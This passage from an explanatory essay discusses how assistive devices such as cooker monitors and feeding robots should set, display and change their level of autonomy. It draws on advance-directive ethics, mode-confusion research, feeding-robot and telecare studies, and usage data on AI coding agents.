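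| Who confirms the trigger | Whoever worries most decides that the time has come | The occupational therapist, after visiting him and hearing his account |
| When it lapses | One bad month changes the setting for good | Three months after the higher level starts, unless the therapist confirms it again |

The lower the number in the trigger, the more often it will be reached by chance. Suppose a cook whose memory has not changed forgets a pan once every two months on average, at random. A trigger of two forgotten pans in a month would give at least one false alarm in about two years out of three. A trigger of three would do so in only about one year in six, and a cook who had started forgetting a pan every week would still reach it in about 80% of months. Because even a good trigger will sometimes be wrong, a person should confirm each alarm.

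That person needs a deputy, because the record may take effect years after the father writes it. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) criticises care systems that assume a relative is always available, and calls for a professional service to take over when there is none. It rejects automating more and more serious decisions for people without family support. If the therapist has left and nobody has replaced her, the monitor should stay at its current level and alert the service responsible for the father's care.

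The record should also include the date, the names of those present and the father's own explanation of the choice. If his daughter later doubts that he had capacity when he made it, she can check these details.

### Asking in advance to be overruled

The father's record leaves open whether he can still stop the monitor once the higher level applies. In psychiatry, some people settle that question in advance with a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, in which they ask professionals to treat them during a future crisis even if they refuse at the time. The second name comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sing. People with bipolar disorder may want such a directive if they know that they refuse help and act against their own values during manic episodes.

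*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains how these directives differ from ordinary psychiatric advance directives. The table adds what each type would mean for a cooker monitor.

| | Ordinary advance directive | Self-binding directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs it | The person alone can | The person and a member of the treatment team |
| Does it consent to compulsory treatment? | No | Yes |
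| Can the person revoke it during the crisis? | Depends on the law and their capacity | No |
| Equivalent for the monitor | "Cut the power without asking me" | "Cut the power even if I tell you to stop" |

The Netherlands has regulated self-binding directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few people complete one and that professionals rarely rely on one to give compulsory care. This suggests that an installer should not expect many users to already have one, though low use is little evidence of whether the directives work for those who do.

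According to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, the main worry is how to be certain that a person's capacity is impaired when professionals use a directive to intervene early. Some directives do not require impaired capacity. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that people usually mean Ulysses contracts to apply despite their resistance, when they are most likely still legally competent. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes a safer model, in which the directive helps an assessor judge capacity and takes effect only if the assessor finds that the person lacks it.

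That model suits a cooker monitor. The father could list his own warning signs, such as putting the electric kettle on the hob. The therapist would use the list when assessing him, but would not decide from it alone whether he had lost capacity.

The comparison with bipolar disorder fits people whose capacity comes and goes better than people whose capacity steadily declines. Someone who has had several manic episodes knows what they are like, and can say after the next one whether the directive was right. The father with bad evenings can likewise review each night's shut-offs the next morning and change the record. A person whose dementia only progresses writes about a condition they have never experienced and cannot later review their choices in the same way.

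Among people who used Let's Talk Tech, 26 of 29 asked to be able to stop using a technology that made them uncomfortable, which is the opposite of self-binding. Nobody should therefore read a user's statement as a request to be overruled unless the user explicitly asks for that and names the step it applies to.

### Whether the earlier choice should win

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether to follow the earlier wishes of a person with dementia who now wants something different. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) defends the earlier choice. He argues that we should respect even choices that seem unwise, because autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. He rejects the view that we respect choices because people usually know their own interests best, since we also let people do what they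 themselves think is bad for them, such as smoking. The view he rejects would give an old instruction little weight, because its writer had never been in the situation it covers.

On this account, a competent person may also decide how others will treat them if they develop dementia, because a life includes its final years. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy. He tests it on the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions and then, after an accident, pleads for one. If the man is still competent, his plea is a new decision and doctors should obey it. If the accident has deranged him, Dworkin thinks the refusal still stands and a transfusion would violate his autonomy. He accepts the same conclusion for dementia, even when the person begs for life-saving treatment, though others may have good reasons to provide it.

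Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, objected that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, she argued that it may be sad that a past interest went unfulfilled, but serving it now is pointless. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argued that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy life and take part in it.

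Dworkin answers by distinguishing two kinds of interest. An interest in enjoying something ends when the enjoyment does, so nobody owes an adult the dolls she loved as a child. But a sailor who cares about his wooden boat wants it to survive, so looking after it for his sake makes sense even after his death. Dworkin calls this second kind critical interests, and he includes among them the wish to avoid an undignified old age.

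In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska rejects Dworkin's view that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests, and questions whether they have lost the capacity for autonomy. She separates two abilities that Dworkin treats together: holding values and working out how to act on them. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be too forgetful to plan a visit but still care deeply about her family. Jaworska argues that the ability to value gives a person's present wishes their authority, and that the people around them should help put those values into practice.

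Others would require even less. *Advance decisions in dementia* defends some right to make present choices because those choices give a sense of liberty. Shelton and Geppert (2025) continue the dispute in an exchange about advance directives on feeding people with dementia.

### When the person protests

Suppose two years later the father has moderate dementia, and the therapist has confirmed the trigger. One evening the monitor counts down and cuts the power. He comes back into the kitchen, jabs at the button and shouts at the monitor to leave his dinner alone.

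If the father has the capacity to make this decision, his protest is a new decision and replaces the old one. If he lacks it, Dworkin's theory seems to favour the shut-off, but Dworkin also requires an actual past decision made with the present circumstances in mind. The father agreed to have the hob shut off, but he may never have considered that this would upset him every night. A guess that he would have put up with it does not meet Dworkin's condition.

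Dresser's approach is to weigh what is good for him now. That includes sparing him distress but also keeping him safe, so it might well support the shut-off too. With a cooker monitor, his earlier wish and his present interests partly coincide. In the philosophers' usual example, a directive to let someone die, the earlier wish is directly opposed to the person's present interest in living.

Dresser's and Dworkin's views differ more sharply when the earlier instruction restricts a device. For example, a diner might have written that his feeding robot must never choose his food. He can no longer use the menu, but he eats contentedly when someone chooses for him. Following the instruction exactly would leave him hungry. Dresser's view gives more support than Dworkin's to a carer who lets the robot choose. Dworkin could allow it as kindness but would still count it as a breach of the diner's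 autonomy. It is hard to believe the diner meant to go hungry, and whoever helped him write the instruction should have asked what the robot should do if he stopped choosing.

On Jaworska's view, the reason for a protest matters. If the father says he is making dinner for his grandchildren, he still values feeding his family, though he can no longer do it safely alone. A carer could cook with him while the monitor is paused. If he is objecting to the alarm, a different sound may be enough. If he cannot give a reason, his distress reveals no particular value but still counts as a harm.

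A carer who hears him shouting also learns that he is awake and in the kitchen, which the monitor had not detected when it started the countdown. He may still not know what is in the pan, so the power can stay off while someone checks. If he keeps protesting, the substitute decision-maker should review the setting before the three months are up.

The installer can prevent much of this uncertainty by adding a sixth question when the father first makes the record: "If you tell it to stop, should it stop?" If he says yes, the monitor needs a cancel button that still works at the higher level. If he says no because he expects to be confused by then, he has written a self-binding directive for one step, and the therapist should sign it with him. If he doesn't know, the record should say so, and nobody should later use that answer as proof that he agreed to be overruled.

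## Showing the current level and making it easy to change

A cancel button only helps a cook who knows that the monitor is about to cut the power. Suppose the father has set the monitor to ask before acting until eight in the evening and to act without asking after that. If he dozes off at half past seven, thinking the evening setting has already started, he will not hear the monitor's question, and the pan will stay hot. Engineers call it mode confusion when a user acts as if the system were at a different level.

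Bredereke and Lankenau (2005), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, define mode confusion as a mismatch between a system's observed behaviour and the user's mental model of that behaviour. "Mode" is a broader term than initiative level and covers any state that affects what the system may do next. Bredereke, in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, turns the definition into a test: as far as the user can perceive, the machine should never do something the mental model rules out or fail to do something the model requires. The father's monitor fails this test because it leaves the power on when he expects the monitor to cut the power.

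### An airliner and a wheelchair

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 was too high as it approached San Francisco. The pilot selected an autopilot mode to descend faster, but it started a climb because the plane was below the altitude selected in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control the plane's speed. The pilot, the second pilot and an observer all failed to notice the change. The plane slowed, sank too low and struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

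The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists the accidental loss of automatic speed control among the probable causes, along with a badly managed descent, poor speed monitoring and a late decision to abort the landing. It adds that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described these complex systems inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. The full report, *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01*, attributes the pilot's mistake to a "faulty mental model" of the automation.

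Rolland, a powered wheelchair in Bremen, uses sonar sensors to steer around obstacles. When the chair drives forward through a curve, its back swings outwards. If it might hit something behind the driver, the software changes the chair's direction or speed. The driver cannot see the obstacle, so the chair seems to deviate from the joystick command for no reason.

Bredereke's team found this problem by analysis, not through an accident. They worked out a user's mental model from an interview and the chair's real behaviour from its program code, then used software to compare the two. This also revealed other mismatches. For example, the chair steers back after passing an obstacle unless the driver has moved the joystick, but the mental model did not correctly track the old joystick position.

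Bredereke traces mode confusion to three causes, each with a different remedy. If the user cannot perceive an event, the designer should add a signal, such as a vibration when Rolland detects something behind the driver. If the user does not know a rule, the remedy is better training or a simpler rule. If the user has forgotten a detail because it seemed unimportant, the instructions should state which details affect safety.

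### What an interface must show

To avoid these confusions, a user needs four pieces of information.

| What to show | What can go wrong without it | On the cooker monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The current level | The user expects a question or a shut-off that never comes | "Asks first. Hob stays on if nobody answers." |
| Who set it, and until when | The user mistakes a deliberate change for a fault, or asks the wrong person to reverse it | "Evening setting, chosen by you. Ends at 7 am." |
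| What the system will do next | The user reacts too late | "Hob switches off in 40 seconds." |
| How to stop it | The user sees the action coming but cannot prevent it | "Press the green button to keep cooking." |

The display should describe the consequences of the current level, including what happens if nobody answers, because the level's name is not enough. The word "HOLD", for example, does not make clear that nothing is controlling the speed. The display should also show how much the stop button stops, since a cook who wants to save one stew may not want to pause the monitor for the whole evening.

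More information can make a display harder to use. In the review *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues found that existing displays are often simple but hard to extend without overloading the user. They consider predictive displays promising. The cooker monitor could therefore show only its level most of the time, and add the countdown and the stop instruction when it is about to act.

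A robot arm can also show its next action by how it moves. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes people who keep steering because they cannot tell that the robot has already guessed the right object. The paper's robot moves in a way that makes its guess clear, for example towards a box of tissues, so that the user can recognise it and let go of the joystick. This only works while the user is watching, and it does not show who set the autonomy level or how to stop the arm.

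### Controls that the user can reach

A person with less movement often has to keep track of more modes. In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020), people using a joystick had five control modes for a robot arm, while those using switches around the head had seven. The head switches could move the arm in only one direction at a time, so the researchers had to divide its movements among more modes. An interface that is clear with a joystick may therefore confuse the people who most need help.

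Speaking a command requires no fine movements, but it doesn't work for someone who cannot speak clearly or has a mouth full of food. Users may also have to remember commands. In *Towards an LLM-Based Speech Interface for Robot-Assisted Feeding*, Yuan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2024) placed a sheet of example commands beside each of 11 older adults who used their robot. The modes can also have memorable names. *Beyond Omakase* (2025) describes a navigation robot for blind people with a "Boss Mode" for influencing how it deals with a crowd, a "Monitor Mode" for learning about the surroundings, and an "Omakase Mode", named after the Japanese custom of leaving a meal to the chef, in which the robot navigates by itself.

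Whether the user can see the display can also change during a task. One of the two people who used Jenamani and colleagues' feeding robot at home had turned off its voice. When the robot held a wiper to his mouth, he could not see the screen and did not know which gesture it was waiting for. He suggested a small display on the gripper. An installer should check that the user can read and change the level in every position the task involves, and when they are tired.

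### A trial at a trade fair

At a rehabilitation trade fair in Düsseldorf, Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024, *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*) tested a way to reduce the work of switching modes. Their software suggested useful directions for moving a robot arm and showed them as arrows on smart glasses. The user could accept a suggestion by moving the arm, or switch to another. The control was "adaptive" because the suggested directions changed with the situation, but the initiative level stayed the same because the user still drove every movement.

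The 24 participants were wheelchair users aged 19 to 68, and all but one had limited or no use of their arms and hands. They had to take a box from a shelf and put it in a basket. Sixteen used head movements and eight used a joystick, depending on what they could manage, and some also tried large buttons. The researchers recorded 81 trials and analysed the 69 without interruptions or major complications.

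Everyone completed the task. Goldau and colleagues plotted the completion times and switch counts but did not state averages. The scales run from 50 to 450 seconds for completion time, from 5 to 45 per trial for changes in the arm's direction of movement, and from 10 to 80 for menu selections. Fetching one box could therefore take minutes and many selections, even with the software's suggestions. The results did not differ significantly between devices, but the groups were small and had different abilities. The study did not compare the suggestions with ordinary mode switching, so it cannot show how much effort they saved.

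The interviews are more useful for designing an interface. Participants were often unsure what the arm would do if they followed an arrow, especially when the movement was curved or involved a rotation. They wanted to know which object the system was aiming for, and some wanted a manual option. Those using head movements kept forgetting which movement gave which command. Of the 12 who then tried the buttons, only three still preferred head control. When asked how much automation they wanted, participants most often chose the middle of the scale, and none chose the top.

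In *Point and Go*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made switching modes easier by changing what each mode does. The user turns the gripper to point at something, then pushes the joystick forward to move the arm in that direction, without changing modes. In the rotation mode, letting go of the joystick undoes the turn. Participants moved a banana, poured cereal and opened a cabinet.

| Average per trial | Standard modes | Point and Go |
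|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 111.9 seconds | 76.8 seconds |
| Mode switches | 11.1 | 7.4 |
| Pauses | 52.7 | 31.2 |

Switching modes less often gives users fewer chances to lose track of the current one. But the 11 participants were aged 22 to 28 and had no disabilities, and they had to tilt and twist a joystick and use three buttons. The design would need changes before someone with head switches could use it.

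### Asking for a change in ordinary words

Language models let users change a setting without finding it in a menu. A diner can say "stop asking me about the spoon", and the software works out which settings to change. FEAST, Jenamani and colleagues' feeding robot, handles a spoken or typed request in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the request with a description of the robot's settings, and proposes specific changes.
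2. Ordinary software checks that each change has the right form and refers to a real setting. If not, the model tries again, up to three times.
3. The software rejects values outside a permitted range. For example, the robot may wait between 5 and 100 seconds before continuing without an answer. A request can also add a step to the robot's routine, but only a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a retreat from a position that the researchers have tested.
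4. The model writes a short summary of what changed and what the software refused, which appears on the user's screen.

Users can also type questions about how the robot currently behaves. The model generates answers from the settings, a log of recent actions and what the robot has detected.

These distance limits worked when an occupational therapist asked for the mouth wiper to come within 3 centimetres of her face. The software rejected the request, and the summary gave the reason. During one meal at home, a researcher lowered the minimum feeding distance from 7 centimetres to 6 because the diner needed it. The diner could adjust the distance in ordinary words, but only a researcher could change the limit.

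However, the range check cannot determine what the user meant. "Stop asking me about the spoon" could plausibly be translated in at least four ways, and FEAST's settings allow all of them.

| What the diner may mean | What the robot would do |
|---|---|
| "Don't ask before picking up food" | Pick up the next bite at once |
| "Don't wait so long for my answer" | Continue after 5 seconds instead of 10 |
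| "Don't ask before bringing it to me" | Bring the food near, then wait for an open mouth |
| "Don't wait for me to open my mouth" | Move the food to the mouth without a signal |

The last is much riskier than the first, because the diner may be talking or coughing when the food arrives.

### How well FEAST worked

The two home users ate six meals over four days, alone, in company and in front of the television. The robot picked up food in about 89% of attempts and delivered it in about 93%. Both users rated their control over the meal higher than with a human caregiver. Their average workload scores were 22 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a typical score of 37. But researchers had to intervene 18 times, mostly for hardware and web page faults, and answer 20 questions. The users could have asked the robot many of these questions, but they could open the page for doing so from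 only one screen.

The therapist, who was new to the system, invented ten situations and adjusted the robot for each. This took 13 requests and two questions, and she preferred the adjusted robot every time. These results show that the method can work, but the home users were co-authors who had helped design the robot, and the therapist was only imagining a diner's needs. Neither test shows whether someone with memory problems could notice and correct a wrong translation.

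### Errors in translation

Jenamani and colleagues' published records of these sessions contain several kinds of error. One home user wanted to remove the confirmation screens, but his request reached the system as "Top show continue confirmation pages", where the first word was probably "Stop". The system set the robot to ask for confirmation, and he corrected it with his next request. The opposite error could remove a question that the user relies on.

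The other home user asked to press a button after taking a sip, and the model applied the change to food and face wiping too. It took five requests and two questions to get the right combination.

The therapist's case is more worrying. She wanted the robot to bring food without waiting for her to open her mouth. Twice the summary indicated that the robot would now continue without her signal, but the model had confused the signal with the confirmation screen. She discovered this only by asking directly, and her third request worked. A false report like this causes mode confusion by giving the user a wrong mental model. Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge that a language model also generates the answers to users' questions, and that these may be wrong too.

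The display of the current level should come directly from the stored settings, with fixed wording for each value. The language model can propose a change, but it should not be the only source of information about whether the change happened. If a user requests a change that lets the system do more without asking, it should take effect only after the user has seen or heard the exact result and accepted it. For example, the system could say, "The robot will pick up food without asking. It will still wait for you to open your mouth." If the user wants the system to ask more often, it is usually safer to apply the change at once.

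The system also needs to identify who is speaking. A dinner guest who says "just let it get on with it" should not be able to change the diner's settings. An urgent "stop" should not pass through a language model. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* reports that an earlier speech-controlled feeding robot had delays and behaved in unintended ways when commands were ambiguous.

### Feeling in control without giving commands

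In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) argue that users can feel in control of a robot without instructing it, if it responds to their natural behaviour. They call this implicit control. They base their argument on interviews and written comments from tests of two feeding robots. WAFFLE uses sensors in a pair of glasses to detect chewing and speech, and waits until the diner is ready. CRAFTT watches the diner's face, head and gaze for signs of discomfort, and adjusts how fast the food approaches and how far away it stops.

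Of the 15 comments about each system's responsiveness, 11 for WAFFLE and 13 for CRAFTT described feeling in control when the robot reacted to the person. Nobody had told CRAFTT's participants that it was adapting. Some people still preferred explicit control. One said that delaying WAFFLE meant "coming up with something" to influence it, and others felt they had to keep unnaturally still. When the sensors missed chewing, people had to watch the robot more closely.

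The comments support the claim that implicit control can feel like control, but not that it is generally better. One researcher coded each set of comments, and some team members had built the robots. Only two of the 43 participants had motor impairments. In *WAFFLE*, all 15 participants without impairments found the timing appropriate when eating alone, both for WAFFLE and for a robot that waited for an open mouth. When they ate with others, 13 approved of WAFFLE's timing, and 13 also approved of a fixed timer.

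Feeling in control also differs from knowing what the robot will do. One CRAFTT participant said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions." But CRAFTT adjusts speed and distance and is not an emergency stop. A diner who trusts a grimace to stop the fork may reach for the button too late. The risk is greater for someone whose condition affects their facial expressions. Gupta and colleagues recommend cues that people can easily understand, and suggest designers can combine implicit control with an explicit safety override.

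Implicit control therefore suits small adjustments within a level the user has accepted, such as waiting while they chew, but it is a poor way to change the level itself. If a cooker monitor stopped asking after a few irritated replies, the cook might welcome the silence without realising that the monitor would now cut the power unannounced. The monitor should instead propose the change and wait for an answer. Even small automatic adjustments should appear in a record that the user can open and reset, so that a diner can find out why the fork stops too far away.

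## Whether settings are changed after installation

People may leave a setting alone even when it is easy to see and change. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to record every setting at installation, then every later change, who made it and why. To study this in robots that give physical help, they would first need more of them in homes. *Towards In-Home Deployments of Physically Assistive Robots*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, describes in-home deployments of these robots as "few and far between".

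### Ten meals with a feeding robot

The closest direct observation comes from a feeding robot that Nanavati and colleagues took to one man's home for five days. He was 43, had quadriplegia, and operated the robot's web page with a mouth joystick. He ate ten meals with the robot, in his wheelchair on three days and in bed on two. The table lists the main settings he could change.

| Setting | What it controls |
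|---|---|
| Arm positions | Where the arm waits above the plate, where it rests with food on the fork, and where it looks for the diner's face |
| Final approach | How far from the mouth the fork stops, and its speed near the mouth |
| Auto-continue after picking up food | Whether the robot moves on by itself if it detects food on the fork, and goes back to the plate if not |
| Auto-continue towards the mouth | Whether it approaches by itself once it detects a face at the expected distance |
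| Auto-continue away from the mouth | Whether it withdraws by itself once it detects that the fork is empty |

Only the three auto-continue settings are initiative levels. By default, the robot waited for the diner's input at all three points. He could also pause the arm whenever it was moving and choose its next action, or drive it himself at any time (teleoperation).

He began every meal by checking the arm positions saved from earlier meals. The height of the plate, the tilt of the bed and the location of his laptop varied, so he adjusted the positions first to fit his surroundings and then to suit his taste. He tested each movement and corrected it until the arm kept well clear of his computer, or until the camera found his face reliably. Settings could not fix every problem. When reflections from his forehead confused the face detection, he had a caregiver put a cap on his head.

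In some lighting, the detection was so unreliable that he did not want the robot to approach his face by itself. Driving the arm to his mouth took many movements, so he moved the resting position to a point from which one joint could swing the fork straight to his mouth with a single button press. He also took over at times when the robot had trouble picking up food. The robot delivered at least 80% of bites by itself at six of the ten meals, and picked up at least 80% by itself at five.

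This is good evidence that a user will change settings often if the surroundings require it and the menu is within reach. It is weaker evidence about initiative levels, because most of the changes that Nanavati and colleagues describe concern where the arm went, and the participant usually took control because the automation had failed. His choices therefore don't show how much he would have left to a robot that worked well, though he did want the robot to manage its own model of nearby obstacles. The paper does not report how many changes he made or how often he used auto-continue.

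A setting can also remain unchanged even though the user wants to change it. One user of a feeding system wanted the fork to approach from below his line of sight, but no adjustment achieved this. A record of his final settings would show an approach at eye level, which he had tried to avoid.

He was not a typical user, because he had helped design the system and was a co-author of the paper. Researchers set up the robot before each meal, tested it on a few bites and monitored the software while he ate. He said that if the researchers had not been there, he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and then taken another. He also expected that if setting up and adjusting the robot took too long, his caregivers would offer to feed him instead, and he thought that would be reasonable. Five days is too short to learn whether he would have kept checking the positions at every meal for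 a year.

Five other people each used the robot for one meal on a university campus, but these sessions cannot show whether ordinary users change settings. The researchers showed them everything except the customisation menu and teleoperation, because one of the co-designers had advised that people concentrate on the main features at first.

In an earlier home trial, reported in *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates*, Grice and Kemp (2018) gave a man with severe quadriplegia free use of a two-armed robot for seven days. He used it for self-care and household tasks, and in ways the researchers had not planned. But the robot had only low-level autonomy, such as closing its gripper by touch, so the trial could provide little evidence about how people choose between levels of autonomy.

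### Telecare and home sensors

Far more people live with telecare, which connects alarms and sensors in the home to a call centre or a relative. For *The Day-to-Day Co-Production of Ageing in Place* (2014), Procter, Greenhalgh and colleagues visited 40 people aged 60 to 98 at home in the UK, at least three times each. Some had abandoned their devices, and a few had deliberately disabled them. Relatives often adapted equipment with whatever was to hand. Visitors to one 90-year-old woman kept brushing against the alarm button by her front door, so her son taped a jam-jar lid over it. The researchers blame such crude solutions partly on how few ways there are to adjust the devices.

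In *Placing assistive technology and telecare in everyday practices of people with dementia*, Lariviere, Poland and colleagues (2021) followed nine households in England through up to six monthly visits, for a total of 208 hours of observation. Their accounts include four clear changes to equipment.

| Equipment | What changed | Who changed it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall detector | A wrist model replaced a pendant | The user's son, through the provider | After a fall about 12 weeks after installation |
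| Spoken reminder to lock the door | The recording went off, but the device stayed by the door | The user, who had mild cognitive impairment | Not reported |
| Bed sensor | The cable came out | The user, who had severe dementia | Not reported |
| Cooker with an automatic shut-off | The building's manager decided to remove the cooker | The manager, with the approval of the family friend who cared for the user | After a kitchen fire several months into the study |

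Only silencing the reminder clearly changed the device's initiative level, from prompting the man to doing nothing. Other members of his household had found the recording annoying. He insisted that seeing the silent device still reminded him to lock up, and the researcher saw this happen several times. A usage log would have recorded the device as switched off, even though it was still helping him.

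The fall detector was meant to call for help automatically but did not do so in the fall at 12 weeks. After that, the son reminded his mother every day to press the button. In a later fall she broke her leg, and the wrist model failed to detect that one too, but she remembered to press the button. In practice, the family had replaced an automatic alarm with a manual one, a change that the device's settings would not have shown.

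The kitchen fire started after the user's granddaughter fell asleep while cooking at night, woke to a smell of burning, and moved the hot pot onto the worktop. The worktop began to melt, and the cupboards above it caught fire. The cooker monitor's shut-off could do nothing about a pot that was no longer on the cooker. The user had not been involved and wanted to keep cooking, but she lost her cooker and could no longer choose to prepare her own meals. Lariviere and colleagues do not describe any attempt at a smaller change.

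In another household, a motion sensor kept reporting activity, so a daughter believed her father often got up and walked around. In the fifth month, she and the researcher noticed his dog jumping onto the couch in front of the sensor. She had seen no reason to adjust the sensor because its reports were reassuring.

A household can also change while the device stays the same. One man's son used to visit at weekends to check that his father had eaten, but telephoned instead after his father started wearing a fall detector. A setting that was safe with daily visits may be less safe once they stop.

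Relatives did much of the work in all these accounts. *The everyday use of assistive technology by people with dementia* likewise found that family carers had to keep helping the person use even simple devices, for example by telling them to look at the clock or reassuring them when an alarm sounded. Without such a carer, a device may stay on its original settings for as long as it is used.

Professionals change settings when it is their job. *Implementation difficulties and solutions for a smart-clothes assisted home nursing care program* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a sensor vest and home monitors used by 12 older people in Taiwan, seven with dementia and five recovering from a broken hip. The team created a formula to reset the alarm thresholds as the hip patients recovered, and adjusted the thresholds for people with dementia to distinguish high from low activity. A research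 nurse visited each home weekly for the first month and telephoned to find out why alarms had gone off. The study shows that a threshold can become wrong within a few months, but not that anyone would notice without a research team. The team had approached 196 patients to recruit these 12.

Larger studies have counted the devices installed. *Differences in assistive technology installed for people with dementia living at home* (Curnow, Rush and colleagues, 2021) recorded 1,335 devices that English councils installed for 451 people over six months, about three each. The choice of devices depended more on who the person lived with and how much support they had than on their risk or cognitive impairment. If the household largely determines which devices are installed, a partner's death or a daughter's move is a good reason to review them.

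Woolham, Steils and colleagues surveyed 152 English councils for *Outcomes for older telecare recipients*, and 114 replied. The councils varied considerably in how they assess people for telecare and review its use. When asked why people have telecare removed, apart from death or a move into care, 66 councils cited changed needs, 44 cited cost, 37 said people "just can't get on with it", 29 cited devices that acted at the wrong time or failed to work, and only three cited privacy. These are the councils' impressions, not the users' own answers. Still, some alarms that go off at the wrong time need a new threshold, and a service that offers only to keep or remove the device will lose users it could have helped by adjusting it.

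None of these studies tracked every setting from installation onwards, so they give no figure for how many initiative levels stay at the default. The wheelchair trial in British Columbia cannot provide one because researchers chose the mode each time. The interviews about companion robots covered what people would accept, not what they did with a robot over months. The interviews with long-term owners of wheelchair-mounted arms come closer, but they relied on owners' memories rather than a record of their settings.

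### Comparisons with usage logs

Software companies can count changes to settings automatically. The best comparison is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examines Claude Code, an AI system that writes and runs computer code. By default, users must approve each action, but they can change this setting to let the system take every action without asking.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by roughly 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the system more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in.

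The rise could have happened without anyone changing the setting. Imagine 100 new users, of whom 20 always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 stop using the product and nobody changes the setting, the rate of automatic approval doubles from 20% to 40%, or 20 of the remaining 50 users. Anthropic attributes the gradual rise partly to growing trust, which is plausible, but the published rates are consistent with either explanation. They are also shares of sessions, so 40% could mean that two users in five always use automatic approval or that everyone uses it for some tasks.

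People are also more likely to change this setting than a cooker monitor's. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A question before every action quickly becomes a nuisance at that rate, whereas a cooker monitor might ask twice a month. A programmer usually has the authority to change the setting and can undo many mistakes, while an older cook may be able to do neither. The percentages therefore cannot predict what a cook or a diner will do.

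An assistive service should still use Anthropic's method of measurement and count interruptions as well as approvals. Suppose a father switches his cooker monitor from asking to acting, then cancels half of its shut-offs. He would seem to trust the monitor if we looked only at the level, but the cancellations would mean that he is still supervising it closely or dislikes the new level.

Anthropic's later study also found that, in an average session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Some diners likewise want to choose the food and leave the fork angle to the robot. Logs should record each step separately, because a single autonomy score would hide this difference.

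Automated insulin pumps and smart thermostats resemble assistive systems more closely in one respect, since they run in the background of daily life. But their most familiar settings are targets for blood glucose and room temperature. Changing either target changes what the machine aims for, not how far it may act without asking. A log could therefore contain many new targets even if the user had never changed the device's level of initiative. Records of users suspending automatic dosing or overriding the heating schedule would be more useful for comparison.

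### Four reasons for an untouched setting

The simplest explanation for an unchanged setting is that it suits the user, which is more likely if the installer chose it carefully. In the Canadian trial *Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies’ Influence on Home Care Clients’ Ability to Stay*, the supplier visited each client and their caregiver, explained the options, and tailored the sensors to both of them. A monitor left unchanged for a year after such a visit may be doing what everyone wants.

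The user may also not know that the setting exists or what it does. A cook whose monitor has never asked him a question has had no chance to find out what happens if he doesn't answer. Staff may not know either. In Woolham and colleagues' survey, councils most often said that a manufacturer or supplier trained their telecare assessors, and the most common length of training was between half a day and one day.

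A user may also know which setting they want but be unable to select it. Small print, a forgotten password, a menu that needs steady hands or the layout of the home can prevent them. Procter and colleagues describe a woman who stopped sending blood pressure readings after a hospital stay because she could no longer climb the stairs to the equipment. The man with the feeding robot could reach every menu, but none offered the approach he wanted.

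Finally, settings may go unchanged because nobody has the authority to change them, or because everyone thinks somebody else does. Procter and colleagues met a man of 70 whose flat had smoke, heat and carbon monoxide sensors from various building schemes. He had no part in the decision to install them, and nobody had tried to connect them to his telecare alarm. In a case like this, the resident, the landlord and the telecare service could each reasonably assume that connecting them was someone else's job.

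Waiting longer does not reliably separate these explanations. Suppose that a user who was free to change a level would do so at random, once every three months on average. The chance of no change would be 72% over the first month, 37% over the first three months and 5% over the first nine. Even after nine months, the lack of change would suggest only that the assumption was wrong, and would not show which of the four reasons applied.

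### Tests that tell them apart

An installer or therapist can test each explanation directly in one visit and a short trial.

| Reason | Test | Sign that this is the reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user does not know | Ask what the device will do next, what happens if nobody answers, and what else it could do | A wrong answer, or no alternative named | Demonstrate the current level and the ones on either side |
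| The user cannot reach it | Ask the user to change the level and change it back, with their own controls and at the time of day they use the device | They fail, give up or need someone else's hands | Provide another control, a shortcut or a wider range |
| Nobody has authority | Ask everyone involved who may approve a change, then follow one real request | The answers conflict, or the request has no decision after a week | Name one decision-maker and a deputy |
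| It suits the user | Let the user live with a neighbouring level for a week, if it is safe, and then choose | They go back to the old level and can say why | Keep it, and record that they chose it |

The test of whether the autonomy level suits the person should come last, because people can choose freely only once they know the options, can reach them and are allowed to use them. If the person has a poor memory, the installer should trigger a real question or shut-off and ask them what it means, since they may understand more at the stove than they can describe from memory.

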